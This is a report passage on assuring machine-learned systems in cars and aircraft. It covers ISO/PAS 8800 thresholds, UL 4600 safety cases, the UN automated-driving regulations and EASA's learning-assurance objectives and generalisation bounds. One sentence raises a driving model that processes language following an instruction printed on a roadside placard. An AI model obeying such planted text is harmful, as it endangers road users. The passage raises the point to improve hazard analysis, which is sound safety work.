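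The thresholds must also be linked to the risk target. Abbaspour and colleagues use an illustrative target of one undesired event, such as a collision, per million kilometres. At 100 km/h, one false classification in ten hours is one per thousand kilometres. The module can therefore meet the target only if no more than one false classification in a thousand leads to such an event. This fraction has the same role as the three probabilities in SOTIF's Annex C, and it deserves at least as much attention from the auditor as the 99%. Abbaspour and colleagues propose measuring the resulting risk in tests and tightening the thresholds if it is too high, for example by raising 0.80 to 0.85.

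ISO/PAS 8800 allows developers to refine safety requirements as they learn from testing, which is sensible because early requirements are often wrong. But a team could use the same freedom to loosen a threshold that its model had failed. To detect this, an assessor needs the history of each threshold, with the reason for every change, as well as its final value. This method works for any architecture, though it takes far more skill than checking a table.

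Products are also hard to compare when each project sets its own thresholds. One manufacturer may require a score of 0.90 and another 0.80, and both may comply, perhaps rightly if the second car has a better backup. In June 2026, ISO's committee began two technical reports that could narrow these differences. DIN, the German standards body, lists the first as *Methods and metrics for evaluating road vehicle AI safety*. The second is on applying ISO/PAS 8800 to automotive use cases. Common metrics would make audits easier, but a metric based on bounding boxes or confidence scores would tie the rules to models that produce them.

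## UL 4600 and the UN driving rules: approval by safety case

ISO/PAS 8800 leaves each project to write an assurance argument for its AI system. UL 4600, an American standard for vehicles that drive without human supervision, extends this idea to the whole vehicle, as do the United Nations rules on automated driving that governments adopted in June 2026. Under both, an assessor mainly examines the argument. Engineers call the argument and its evidence a safety case.

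### A safety case in miniature

A claim in a safety case is a statement that something is safe enough. The evidence consists of test results, records and analyses, and the argument is the reasoning that connects them to the claim. UL (2023) outlines an example in the scope statement of UL 4600, about a driverless car whose operational design domain excludes snow. Unforecast snow can still start during a trip, so the developer argues that the car can stop in its lane despite the snow, and that such stops will be rare enough for the added risk to be acceptable. The figures below are invented.

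| Part | Content |
|---|---|
| Claim | Unforecast snow causes no more than one injury in 10 million hours of driving. |
| Argument | Such snow is rare, the car stops when it starts, and a stopped car seldom causes an injury. |
| Evidence on weather | In local records, unforecast snow starts once in 20,000 hours of driving. |
| Evidence on the car | In 300 track trials with falling snow, the car stopped every time. |
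| Evidence on stopped cars | In crash data, one stop in 1,000 leads to an injury. |

The injury rate is then (1/20,000) × (1/1,000) = 5 × 10^−8 per hour, or one injury every 20 million hours, which is half the limit.

Now a reviewer asks where the crash data came from and learns that nearly all the stops were on dry roads. Drivers need much more distance to brake for a stationary car in fresh snow. If one stop in 200 leads to an injury in those conditions, the rate rises to one injury in 4 million hours and the claim is false. Specialists call this kind of objection a defeater. Every piece of evidence in the table is still true, but the crash data no longer support the step that relied on them. The developer could repair the case by keeping the cars off the road whenever the forecast shows even a small chance of snow. If that made unforecast snow five times rarer, the rate would return to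 one injury in 20 million hours.

The track trials raise a second defeater. By the formula used earlier for test driving, 300 successes show at 95% confidence only that the car stops at least about 99% of the time. The fragment also does not address what happens when the car fails to stop.

A safety case also shows which evidence a new model architecture invalidates. If a transformer replaces the convolutional network that recognises snow, the weather records still hold, but the developer has to repeat the 300 trials. An end-to-end network may have no separate part that recognises snow, but the developer can still run the same trials on it because they record only whether the car stops.

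### What UL 4600 fixes

UL 4600 grew out of a talk at UL in April 2018, a month after an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona. The standard's lead technical contributor was Phil Koopman of Carnegie Mellon University and the firm Edge Case Research. When the first edition came out in April 2020, he summed it up in Mobility Engineering's *Underwriters Labs Publishes First AV Safety Standard*: "We're not standardizing the product. We're standardizing the safety case." A developer may choose any sensors, computers and logic, but has to follow the standard's rules in explaining why the result is safe.

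Each clause states a requirement and then lists "prompt elements", which are hazards, pitfalls and conditions that the safety case has to consider. Some are fairly exotic, such as lightning striking a moving vehicle, or pieces of black tyre tread that the car has to detect on a freshly paved black road. The prompts come in four grades:

| Grade | What the developer has to do |
|---|---|
| Mandatory | Address the prompt in every safety case |
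| Required | Address it unless it is inherently inapplicable to the vehicle |
| Highly recommended | Address it or give a reason for leaving it out |
| Recommended | Treat it as optional good practice |

A developer may address a prompt by excluding the condition from the operational design domain instead of making the vehicle handle it, but must then argue that the exclusion creates no unacceptable risk. In UL's example, a car uses its map to avoid unpaved roads. Its safety case must also cover paved roads that temporarily have no lane markings during resurfacing but are still open to traffic. This rule is useful because developers could otherwise use exclusions to hide difficult hazards.

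UL 4600's omissions are also deliberate. UL states that the standard contains no pass/fail criteria for safety, sets no acceptable level of risk and mandates no technology. A developer may use ISO 26262 and SOTIF to support parts of the argument but need not conform to either. The standard also doesn't cover whether human supervisors and drivers can perform their roles. For example, if a driverless car wrongly tries to hand control to a passenger with three seconds' warning, UL 4600 covers the car's error in attempting the handover, but not whether three seconds is long enough.

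UL 4600 doesn't include risk criteria, so a developer could build a well-formed case around a level of risk that most people would reject. UL calls the requirements necessary but possibly not sufficient for an acceptable safety case, and leaves it to law and policy to settle what risk society should accept. *Developing Safety Case for Automated Driving following UL 4600 & ISO 5083* (Mudunuri, Almasri and Fan, 2026) proposes filling this gap by using UL 4600 together with ISO 5083, a document on designing and validating automated driving that includes risk criteria and validation metrics.

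An assessor independent of the development team must examine the safety case, but may work for the same company. Koopman encouraged developers to hire an outside firm. A company that passes receives no certificate and doesn't have to announce the result, so "the only people that know about it are the people in the room". A customer or regulator who wants to rely on the result has to ask who the assessor was.

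### Prompts about machine learning

UL 4600's clauses on machine learning require the developer to argue that the training and test data are adequate, that the model tolerates variation in its inputs, and that later changes to its behaviour will not compromise safety. The prompts cover familiar weaknesses such as overfitting, in which a model fits its training examples closely but does badly on new ones. No clause requires or forbids a particular model architecture, and the prompts apply as well to a transformer as to a convolutional network. A developer could use AMLAS to build a detailed argument about the model itself.

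The standard is also less tied to supervised learning than ISO/PAS 8800. Its scope covers training data and the effects of inaccurate or incomplete simulation models, which matter a great deal for a planner that learned to drive in a simulator. The scope statement does not mention the reward used to train such a planner. But UL describes the lists as non-exhaustive and expects developers to add whatever is relevant to their own vehicle, so a careful team would include the reward.

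But prompts mainly help a team that has overlooked something, and they reflect what experts knew when they last revised the list. A driving model that also processes language might follow an instruction printed on a roadside placard. An engineer used to ordinary image classifiers would have no reason to think of this, and neither would a committee that met before such models drove cars. When the architecture changes, the old prompts still make sense, but the list becomes less complete.

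The standard needs frequent revision to stay complete. In 2020 UL expected to update it about once a year, and it published new editions in March 2022 and March 2023, the second of which is the third edition and still current. According to CPSC's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a notice from the American consumer product safety agency, the committee met in April 2026 to discuss further proposals, including an annex with an example safety case.

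### Indicators that reopen the case

A safety case contains predictions, and some will be wrong. UL 4600 requires developers to define safety performance indicators. Each indicator compares a measurement from the vehicles with a threshold taken from a claim in the case. If the measurement crosses the threshold, the claim is false and the developer has to reopen the case, even if nobody has been hurt.

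In the snow example, the developer would count how often unforecast snow catches a car on the road. If it happens once in 5,000 hours rather than once in 20,000, the argument has failed. As with a SOTIF validation target, the event is far more frequent than the injury it could lead to, so fleet data would reveal the error much sooner than injuries would. The indicator concerns the weather, so it works the same way after a change of architecture.

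A good early indicator has to predict harm, and the European Commission has tested some candidates. GlobalAutoRegs (2026), a service that tracks and summarises vehicle regulation documents, describes an October 2026 Commission paper that used 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes from SHRP2, an American study that recorded volunteers driving. The distance to the vehicle ahead distinguished crashes from normal driving with an area under the curve of 0.883, meaning that it would rank a randomly chosen crash as more dangerous than a randomly chosen stretch of normal driving about 88% of the time. Time to collision, the time left before impact if neither vehicle changes speed, scored 0.832.

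These are fairly good results for such simple measures, and neither measure depends on how a car's software works. But the results come from human drivers. A computer that reacts faster than a person might follow closely without much danger, and a learned driving system might crash when the distance ahead looks normal. Somebody should check such an indicator against the crashes of automated vehicles before a regulator relies on it.

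### The case against safety cases

In September 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod, a surveillance aircraft, caught fire over Afghanistan soon after refuelling in the air, and all 14 people on board died. Fuel had probably escaped and reached a hot air duct. The manufacturer, BAE Systems, had recently prepared a safety case for the Nimrod fleet, with the defence firm QinetiQ as independent adviser. In *The Nimrod Review* (2009), the lawyer Charles Haddon-Cave found that the people involved had assumed from the start that an aircraft with thirty years of service was safe anyway. The work became a paperwork exercise. BAE left about 40% of the hazards "open" and 30% "unclassified", but the safety case was still approved.

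Nancy Leveson of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, who ran the 27-version experiment described earlier, turned this into a general criticism in *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011). People who set out to show that a system is safe tend to look for evidence that it is and discount evidence that it isn't. Leveson wanted analysts to try to show that the system is unsafe, as they do in traditional hazard analysis. She also found very little research on whether safety cases improve safety.

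The criticism is serious because a biased process produces equally persuasive cases for good and bad systems. If a company decides to launch a car and then has its engineers write the case, the document will be persuasive whether or not the car is safe. Both probabilities in the ratio R introduced earlier then approach 1. A large language model can now draft such a document in minutes, so good prose is even weaker evidence of careful work.

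Defenders of safety cases can point out that Haddon-Cave wanted to keep them, but make them shorter, have people who know the equipment write them, and call them "risk cases". Bloomfield and Rushby's *Assurance 2.0* (2020) builds Leveson's sceptical attitude into the method by requiring authors to search for defeaters and record how they resolved each one. UL 4600's prompts serve a similar purpose, because an author who wants to confirm a conclusion still has to consider awkward questions that somebody else wrote.

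Prompts protect better against forgetting a hazard than against misjudging one. The Nimrod team had listed a fire hazard in the relevant part of the aircraft but had assessed it badly, so a longer list would probably not have saved the crew, though a competent and sceptical reviewer might have. The assessor's skill therefore matters much more to a safety case than to a table of methods. In the snow example, no clause can guarantee that the assessor will think to ask whether the roads in the crash data were dry.

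Confirmation bias can also affect an engineer filling in the tables of ISO 26262, who wants the product to pass too. Hawkins, Habli and colleagues (2013) compared safety cases with prescriptive standards in *Assurance Cases and Prescriptive Software Safety Certification*. They worked out how a developer would justify the software of an aircraft's wheel brakes, first with an assurance case and then under prescriptive guidelines, and concluded that the approaches complement each other. The guidelines specify what evidence to produce, while the argument explains why that evidence is enough for the particular system, so even a developer who has followed every prescription benefits from writing the argument down.

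Their example was conventional software, where decades of practice support the prescriptions. A new kind of learned model has no such practice behind it, so approval depends more on the safety argument, even though assessors have the least experience in judging arguments about such models. This favours including some fixed content in the argument, as American aviation researchers have proposed with their Overarching Properties, rather than using method tables, which would give the assessor a false sense of certainty.

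Safety cases are also as hard to compare as the thresholds each project sets under ISO/PAS 8800. Koopman responds that UL 4600 allows no flexibility in how developers describe safety. A common structure does help readers find information, but each developer still chooses its own acceptable risk.

### Regulation 157: limits in metres and seconds

The World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations, the UN body in Geneva that votes on vehicle rules, has tried both approaches. In June 2020 it adopted Regulation 157, on automated lane keeping. A car with this feature drives itself within its lane on a motorway, and the driver may attend to something else but has to take over on request. The original text allowed speeds of up to 60 km/h, and an amendment later raised the maximum to 130 km/h. It contains limits such as these:

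| Situation | Limit in Regulation 157 |
|---|---|
| Following another vehicle at 60 km/h | A gap of at least 1.6 seconds, or 26.7 metres |
| The driver ignores a request to take over | The car may begin its own stopping manoeuvre after 10 seconds at the earliest |
| The car brings itself to a stop | Braking should normally not exceed 4 m/s² |

For a slower vehicle that cuts in from the next lane, the regulation has a formula. The car must avoid a collision if, when the other vehicle enters the lane, the time to collision is more than

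v / (2 × 6) + 0.35 seconds

where v is the closing speed in metres per second. A car that brakes at 6 m/s² needs a distance of v²/(2 × 6) to lose that speed. Dividing by v turns the distance into a time, and 0.35 seconds allows for the delay before the brakes take full effect. Suppose the automated car is driving at 60 km/h and the other vehicle at 40. The closing speed is 5.6 metres per second, so the limit is about 0.81 seconds, or a gap of 4.5 metres. If the gap is any larger, a collision means that the car has failed. (The regulation also requires that the other vehicle's sideways movement was visible for at least 0.72 seconds beforehand.)

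An inspector can check this on a test track, and two inspectors should get the same answer. The rule is an outcome requirement. It is very durable because its numbers, though precise, are not specific to any architecture, so the same wording applies to handwritten code, a convolutional network or a single network that drives the whole car.

They do make it specific to a task. A few formulas cover much of what can happen in a motorway lane, but nobody can write a cut-in formula for some of the scenes a robotaxi may meet in a city. In one example that UL uses to illustrate its scope, a crowd has spilled into the street at a fire, with hoses on the ground and the traffic lights out, and injured people are calling for driverless cars to take them to hospital. Fixed manoeuvres also have the same weakness as the emission test that Volkswagen exploited, because a developer can train a model for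 them.

From the start, Regulation 157 included an audit of the manufacturer's safety work alongside track tests. The European Union gave this kind of assessment a larger role in its 2022 regulation on fully automated vehicles. That regulation sets parameters for traffic scenarios and criteria for assessing whether the manufacturer's own safety concept covers the relevant scenarios and hazards.

### The 2026 rules

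Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026) reports that on 24 June 2026 the World Forum moved most of the way to relying on safety arguments. It adopted two texts with largely the same technical content because its members belong to two different treaties. UN Regulation 185 comes under a 1958 agreement, whose parties approve vehicles before sale and recognise each other's approvals. Global Technical Regulation 26 comes under a 1998 agreement, whose parties include countries such as the United States, where manufacturers certify their own vehicles.

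Neither text has changed national law automatically. The United Nations (2026) notified governments of Regulation 185 on 30 July. The regulation will count as adopted after six months unless more than a fifth of the parties object, so it cannot enter into force before the end of January 2027. Each party to the 1998 agreement decides through its own procedures what to do with the global technical regulation.

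Japan's representative, who co-chaired the drafting group, explained the new approach to the World Forum in March. He said the drafts rely more on the safety management system, the safety case and monitoring in service "than on strict test methods and pass/fail criteria" (GlobalAutoRegs, *Automated Driving Systems*, 2026).

A safety management system is the set of procedures a company uses to find and control risks, from development until the last vehicle is taken out of service. Auditors check it periodically. This is what Coglianese and Lazer call management-based regulation, and it applies to the organisation rather than to any particular car.

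The safety case covers the automated driving system itself. The law firm Sidley Austin calls it the draft's "center of gravity" in *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles*. The manufacturer must describe where and in what conditions the system will operate, identify the hazards, and show with claims, arguments and evidence that no unreasonable risk remains. Unlike UL 4600, the UN rules also cover features that hand control back to a human.

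The evidence has to come from simulation, test tracks and public roads. Each compensates for weaknesses in the others, since a simulator can run thousands of dangerous cut-ins but may represent wet tarmac badly. Manufacturers therefore have to show that their simulators are credible, and assessors check this. The authorities may also run their own confirmatory tests. Draft guidance from the spring, summarised by GlobalAutoRegs (2026), allows these tests inside the operational design domain, at its boundary or outside it. This makes them harder to train for than the published manoeuvres in Regulation 157.

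After approval, manufacturers have to monitor their vehicles, report critical events quickly and submit periodic reports on broader trends. The vehicles also carry a recorder for safety data. This information can be used to correct mistakes in the safety case. Consumer Reports (2026), the American consumer organisation, asked for reports to include the miles driven, because crash counts mean little without them. The same lack of mileage data had limited the researchers who could compare only Waymo with human drivers.

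Regulation 157 uses a formula, but the new texts state their requirements in words. A system's driving "shall not cause a collision", and it has to be at least as safe as that of a competent and careful human driver. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* describes that driver as a general concept and a technology-neutral comparator. Manufacturers explain how they define and apply the concept, and no approach is presumed to be better. One company might compare its crash rate with that of a selected group of drivers, and another might model how quickly an attentive person brakes.

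The drafters also avoided numbers when explaining how much testing is enough. The guidance encourages manufacturers to justify which scenarios they use, and how many, to test the fallback response, which is the system's reaction when it can't continue driving. The drafters removed an earlier draft's references to numbers of users and to statistical methods for choosing a sample size. A separate passage on tests with human participants still encourages manufacturers to present sample-size calculations.

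### Who wanted firmer criteria

The American government asked for public comments on the draft in January 2026, and both carmakers and consumer advocates objected to its "competent and careful" benchmark. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026), whose members make most of the vehicles sold in the United States, complained that the benchmark defines no baseline and no way to demonstrate equivalence. Consumer Reports said a comparison with a hypothetical driver is insufficient without objective evaluation criteria.

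Their reasons differ. American law requires vehicle safety standards to be objective, because manufacturers certify their own cars and must be able to tell whether they comply. The Alliance fears that open-ended duties to cover "reasonably foreseeable" situations would leave manufacturers with infinitely many situations to test, and that lawyers suing a manufacturer would use its safety documents. It also considers the ban on causing collisions unachievable as drafted, and would prefer a standard based on unreasonable risk. Consumer Reports wants criteria that the regulator can enforce if doubts arise once cars are on the road.

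They also disagree about who should review the safety case. Consumer Reports warns that without independent assessment, safety cases could become "unreviewed self-attestations". AAMVA (2026), the association of American state vehicle administrators, praises the draft for setting outcomes and not prescribing sensors or algorithms, but it also wants third parties to review the cases. The Alliance opposes approval before deployment and argues that no jurisdiction has the technical capacity to assess safety cases in the depth described in the draft. It wants companies to be allowed to use internal reviewers, provided they are organisationally separate from the developers.

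The Alliance is right that rules about process set no minimum level of safety. But unreasonable risk, its preferred standard for the time being, is no easier to measure than a careful driver. Its letter also quotes the regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, as acknowledging that the data, methods and metrics for performance standards "do not yet exist". If so, a rule with neither numerical limits nor outside review would leave the manufacturer as the only judge. The Alliance's point about capacity is a good reason to train assessors, and a poor one for doing without them. (Despite its objections, the Alliance supported adoption of the text.)

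The quality of assessment matters even more under the 1958 agreement, because a vehicle approved in one country gains access to the others' markets. Switzerland asked whether a clause on the competence of approval authorities also applied to countries that receive an approved vehicle, and the United Kingdom answered that it applied only to the authority granting the approval. Manufacturers have some incentive to apply where assessors are least demanding, much as New Zealand's builders could choose among competing certifiers. The European Commission has since proposed harmonising the audits of safety management systems.

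China's representative told the drafting body in January that the national rule would follow the UN text but add further, more detailed provisions. Xiao and Ge (2026), in *China Unveils First Mandatory Standards for L3, L4 Autonomous Driving*, report that the standard takes effect on 1 July 2027 and includes a 17-page appendix on what the safety documents must contain. IGARR's *China* (2026) lists both conformity tests and assessment of the safety case among the standard's methods. Combining the two makes sense because tests like those of Regulation 157 can reject a car that fails at ordinary manoeuvres, whatever its architecture, while the safety case can cover situations for which nobody has written a test.

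Europeans have also found gaps since the adoption. In October 2026 the United Kingdom listed requirements in Regulation 185 that have no matching assessment provision, and assessment provisions that have no matching requirement. A requirement that nobody assesses can end up having no effect, even if it is well worded. The Commission proposed objective, measurable criteria for the events that manufacturers have to report, and an explicit link between those reports and a review of the approval.

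### End-to-end driving as a test of neutrality

The new rules mandate no particular technology, but they may still rely on the driving system having separate parts. Under guidance proposed in the spring, if a vehicle collides with something during approval testing, the manufacturer has to analyse the root cause and, if the driving system contributed, show how the final version deals with the causes. Engineers can usually establish whether a system with separate parts failed to detect the obstacle or detected it and planned badly, but with an end-to-end network they may find only that it produced the wrong output.

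Japan raised the issue in October 2026. According to GlobalAutoRegs (2026), Japan acknowledges in its paper that end-to-end systems respond flexibly and depend less on detailed maps, but raises concerns about opaque decisions, poor reproducibility and the difficulty of analysing the causes of accidents. Japan proposes to identify the problems first, then discuss whether such systems need their own requirements, and only then amend the text.

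Like other narrow categories, a special chapter for end-to-end systems would fit many designs poorly, because they combine one large network with conventional safety checks. The rules could instead state the purpose of the duty to analyse causes, which is to prevent the same kind of crash from happening again. A manufacturer could meet the duty by simulating many variations of the crash, finding the range of conditions in which the network fails, and showing that the revised network handles all of them. This would work for any architecture and would be more demanding than a report that blames one component.

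The Netherlands proposed a different addition in the same month, an "AI management system" covering data, model development, testing and changes to models. Auditors would examine the organisation, and the authorities would need neither special test procedures for AI nor a new approval for each model update. In 2022 the carmakers' international association had accepted that a new version of AI software relevant to an approval was itself subject to approval (GlobalAutoRegs, *Views on Artificial Intelligence*, 2022). The Dutch proposal is technology-neutral and would save a great deal of work, but it relies on a good process to keep updates safe. That reliance is least justified for learned models, since even a well-run company can release a worse version after retraining. Manufacturers should at least have to identify which claims in the safety case depended on the old model and test those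 again after each update.

The drafting group has time to settle these questions. Its new mandate provides for at least two rounds of amendments, with final drafts due by January 2029.

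## European aviation guidance: objectives for the learning process

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA), which certifies aircraft in the EU, has published objectives for each stage of a learned model's development. These are much more detailed than the AI management audits that the Netherlands proposed for carmakers. The objectives build on DO-178C and replace the parts that only make sense for handwritten code.

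### From requirement to code in DO-178C

DO-178C consists mainly of process objectives. One is that the source code complies with the low-level requirements, which are detailed enough for a programmer to code from directly. The number of objectives rises with the software's level:

| Level | Worst effect of a failure | Objectives | With an independent checker | Code that tests must cover |
|---|---|---|---|---|
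| A | Catastrophic | 71 | 30 | Statements, branches and MC/DC |
| B | Hazardous | 69 | 18 | Statements and branches |
| C | Major | 62 | 5 | Statements |
| D | Minor | 26 | 2 | No target |

Under the objectives, engineers derive high-level software requirements from the needs of the aircraft system, then low-level requirements, then source code, and finally the program that runs on board. They keep trace records at each step, so a reviewer can find code that serves no requirement.

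Most of the chain applies only from level C upwards. At level D, developers must trace the high-level requirements to the system and test the program against them, but nobody has to review the source code. A small neural network could meet most of level D's 26 objectives as they stand. Many of the objectives that level C adds concern low-level requirements and code, but a network has no low-level requirements because the training algorithm sets its weights directly.

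DO-178C allows engineers to verify configuration data separately from the program only if they can verify all the behaviour that results from the data. Nobody can do that for a large neural network, so developers cannot use this provision for its weights.

RTCA had added supplements to DO-178C to cover earlier techniques, namely model-based design, object-oriented programming and formal methods. For machine learning, the American engineering society SAE International and EUROCAE, a European body for aviation electronics standards, set up a joint committee in 2019. The committee's first publication was SAE International's *Artificial Intelligence in Aeronautical Systems* (2021), known as the Statement of Concerns. SAE International describes it as a gap analysis of how and why existing standards "cannot be reliably used" to certify AI.

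The committee's later slides, SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), attribute the gap to three assumptions in the old standards: engineers work from knowledge they can write down as requirements, people design the software so that others can understand it, and the source code traces to the software's purpose. Machine learning breaks all three, whatever the model architecture or learning paradigm. The committee therefore identified a broader problem than the guidance it later drafted addresses.

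### The W-shaped process

EASA's remedy is learning assurance, which *Concept Paper Issue 02* (March 2024) defines as planned and systematic actions to show, with adequate confidence, that developers have found and corrected the errors in a data-driven learning process. The finished component must meet its requirements at a specified level of performance. It must also work on new inputs (generalisation) and tolerate variations in its inputs (robustness).

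Engineers usually draw conventional development as a V, with requirements and design down the left side and testing up the right. EASA adds a second V to make a W. The first V runs from requirements through data and training to verification of the trained model. In the second, developers convert the model into software and hardware for the aircraft and verify the result. The ordinary process for aircraft systems continues unchanged above both.

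One example is a camera system that finds the runway and shows the pilots how far they are from its centre line. (EASA examined a visual landing system with the Swiss company Daedalean, but the figures here are invented.) The developer first collects the aircraft system's requirements for the component, including those for safety, security and detecting inputs unlike anything in the training data.

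The developer then defines two domains. The operational domain describes the conditions for the whole system, such as visibility of at least 800 metres. The operational design domain (ODD) describes the conditions for the learned component and adds properties that matter only to it, such as contrast or blur from a vibrating camera. The ODD may be narrower than the operational domain. For example, if the model works only when visibility is above 1,500 metres, the rest of the system has to operate without it between 800 and 1,500 metres. Occasionally the ODD is wider, because training on extra conditions improves performance within the operational domain.

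These definitions serve much of the purpose that traceability served in DO-178C, yet *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026), from the German Aerospace Center, notes that EASA gives developers no further guidance on writing them. The paper proposes its own framework. Coverage is also difficult, because an ODD with ten parameters, each divided into five bands, has almost 9.8 million combinations, and the developer can't collect images for each. EASA asks subject experts to review whether the parameters and ranges are correct and complete, so the quality of the ODD is a matter of judgement.

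The developer next sets requirements for the data's accuracy, origin, labelling, completeness and representativeness, and verifies that the data meets them. Learning assurance uses three separate datasets. The training set determines the weights, the validation set helps the developer choose between versions, and the test set is for the final measurement. EASA suggests it could accept some overlap with the test set when a component is less critical. This seems a poor way to save effort. If a fifth of the test images also appeared in training and the model has memorised them, a true error rate of 5% will appear as 4%.

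The developer records the tools and settings used in training. Bezzecchi and colleagues explain that the developer has to qualify the training tools only when claiming that the training process itself produces a safe model. EASA prefers to focus on the frozen model that results. This helps the guidance last, because training tools change even faster than architectures.

Developers must also give engineers and certifiers some explanation of how the model reaches its results. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, this may involve choosing a more interpretable architecture or producing heatmaps that show which pixels most influenced an output. Developers could easily meet this requirement with explanations that reveal little about the model. Adebayo and colleagues found in 2018 that some heatmap methods produce much the same picture after the network's weights are replaced with random numbers,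 so these heatmaps cannot help a certifier distinguish a network that finds runways well from a useless one. EASA accepts that developers won't always be able to explain how a model works and expects them to address the remaining risk with other safety measures.

The second V begins when engineers adapt the trained model to the aircraft's computer, often by rounding its weights to save memory. Suppose the system shows guidance when the model's score for "runway present" is above 0.5. Rounding could turn a score of 0.503 into 0.498, and the guidance would disappear. Objective LM-06 requires the developer to document every such conversion and show that it doesn't degrade the model's behaviour. Bezzecchi and colleagues add that engineers can check this only after putting the pieces of software and hardware together. The check compares the outputs of the original and converted models on the same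 images, so it applies unchanged to any architecture. If the onboard computer changes later, the developer has to analyse which objectives need work again.

### What a generalisation bound can prove

Objective LM-04 requires quantified generalisation bounds, which are upper limits on how much worse the model may perform in operation than in development. Of all the objectives, it comes closest to a test of whether the model performs well. There are two ways to calculate such a limit.

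One uses the test set. If a model makes errors on a fraction Ê of n independent test images, then with confidence 1 − δ its true error rate E satisfies

E ≤ Ê + √( ln(1/δ) / 2n )

With 10,000 images and 95% confidence, the added margin is 1.2 percentage points. The formula does not depend on the model, so a developer who replaces a convolutional network with a transformer can reuse it with fresh images. The images need to be fresh because a developer who tries 100 models on the same test set and keeps the best has selected partly for luck. Even if the developer fixed all 100 models in advance, the margin would rise to 1.9 points.

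The other calculation uses the training set and corrects for how flexible the model is, since a flexible model can memorise its examples. If b is the number of bits needed to write down the weights, one version of the bound is

E ≤ Ê_train + √( (b ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / 2n )

A small network with a million 32-bit weights has b = 32 million. With 100,000 training images, the margin is more than 1,000 percentage points, which is meaningless because an error rate cannot exceed 100%. Reducing the margin to one point would take 111 billion images. Researchers have found tighter versions. In 2017 Dziugaite and Roy guaranteed an error below about 16% for a network that sorted handwritten digits into two groups, but its measured error was about 3%. Bounds of this kind also depend on the architecture, so each new architecture needs its own calculation.

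EASA commissioned a two-year research project, Machine Learning Application Approval (MLEAP), to find practical methods. EASA lists the consortium as Airbus Protect, the French metrology laboratory LNE and the software company Numalis. The project covered generalisation, the completeness and representativeness of data, and robustness, which EASA (2026) calls central to making AI assurance practicable. Satisfying LM-04 still takes more than a routine calculation. Bezzecchi and colleagues describe the evidence for it as typically a mix of extensive testing on varied data and theoretical analysis. Given the arithmetic, most of that evidence has to come from testing.

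The test-set bound has limits too. It assumes that the test images are a random sample of what the aircraft will meet, so it can be no better than the ODD and the data behind it. Successive video frames are not independent, because a smear on the lens affects all of them, so a developer should count whole landing approaches instead of frames. If the system may mislead the pilots on no more than one approach in 100,000, showing this at 95% confidence requires about 300,000 approaches without an error. This is roughly as many landings as Heathrow handles in fifteen months, but an airline group could record them.

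A target of one in 10 million would require 30 million approaches, or most of a year's airline landings worldwide, and one in a billion would require about 75 years of landings. These three targets match the rates that aviation authorities usually associate with major, hazardous and catastrophic failures, although DO-178C doesn't assign failure rates to software. The bound is therefore achievable for components at level C but not at levels B and A.

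### Which techniques the guidance admits

Under Issue 02, EASA will initially accept a component that uses supervised learning only if nothing inside it has an item development assurance level of A or B. EASA says that there is little operational experience with the guidance and that methods for meeting some of the harder objectives, such as the generalisation bounds of LM-04, don't exist yet. For unsupervised learning, it accepts only level D. Unsupervised learning has no correct answers to compare outputs with, so there are no errors to count and Ê has no obvious meaning.

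Aircraft engineers can normally give a part a lower assurance level if an independent part backs it up. EASA doesn't allow this inside a learned component, which is prudent because redundant networks may fail together.

The guidance also limits its scope by the human's role. Level 1 AI assists a person who makes the decisions. Level 2 can act by itself under the oversight of a person who can override it. Level 3 has full authority, with a person monitoring remotely or not at all. These levels are separate from the assurance levels, because an advisory system can be dangerous if pilots rely on it and a fully automatic function can have little effect on safety.

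The agency is now turning the guidance into regulation, prompted by a clause in the EU's AI Act. EASA's *Artificial intelligence trustworthiness* sets out the rulemaking task and takes Issue 02 as its basis. The first formal proposal, NPA 2025-07, came out in November 2025. It covers supervised and unsupervised learning, and Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation* reports that EASA will extend the framework to other techniques later. The comment period closed in March 2026. Ryan (2026), in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*, reports that by September the agency had yet to respond to the comments, and a second proposal applying the framework to particular areas of aviation was still to come.

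Meanwhile, the guidance has moved ahead of the proposed law. EASA (2026) released Proposed Issue 03 of the concept paper in June and took comments until 12 August.

| Document | Techniques covered | Human role | Stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concept Paper Issue 02 | Supervised learning; first objectives for unsupervised learning | Levels 1 and 2 | Published March 2024 |
| NPA 2025-07 | Supervised and unsupervised learning | Levels 1 and 2 | Comments closed March 2026 |
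| Concept Paper Proposed Issue 03 | Adds reinforcement learning and symbolic AI | Adds Level 3 | Comments closed August 2026 |

Symbolic AI draws conclusions from an explicit store of facts and rules. *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), an unsigned blog post on the opening chapters of Issue 03, reports that EASA creates a parallel form of assurance for such systems, in which the knowledge base takes the place of the training data. The post also reports that EASA is cautiously open to ready-made large language models, within strict limits on criticality. This is a notable change because the evidence for a ready-made model has to come mostly from evaluating the model itself.

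Reinforcement learning needs less new theory than its late inclusion in the guidance suggests. A developer could run a trained policy through n independent simulated flights, count the failures, and apply the test-set bound with flights in place of images. The dataset requirements fit less well, as with ISO/PAS 8800, so the developer would also have to show that the simulator resembles real flight and that the reward encourages safe behaviour.

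### ED-324, the industry standard

A concept paper sets out what EASA expects of applicants, but EASA and the FAA normally rely on a common industry standard, such as DO-178C. The joint SAE and EUROCAE committee is writing one for machine learning, which SAE calls ARP6983 and EUROCAE calls ED-324.

The draft is organised around the machine learning constituent, which is one or more models together with the data processing they need to run. Engineers assure it as a single unit. A constituent can include several pieces of software and hardware, such as a program that straightens the camera image and a chip that runs the runway detector, or it can be a small part of one program. The new process applies only to the constituent, and the old standards still apply unchanged to the rest of the system.

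The evidence for the conventional parts therefore remains valid when the model changes, as it does under ISO 26262, but an end-to-end network would leave few such parts outside the boundary.

The committee has also had to reconcile learned models with a tradition in which software is either right or wrong. It states in its slides that a deployed model is software and is "either correct and qualified" or incorrect and not qualified, and it equates safety in machine learning with performance at set thresholds. Together, these statements imply that a model is correct if its error rate is no higher than its requirements allow. This is workable, but it relies on whoever sets the threshold knowing what the rest of the aircraft can tolerate.

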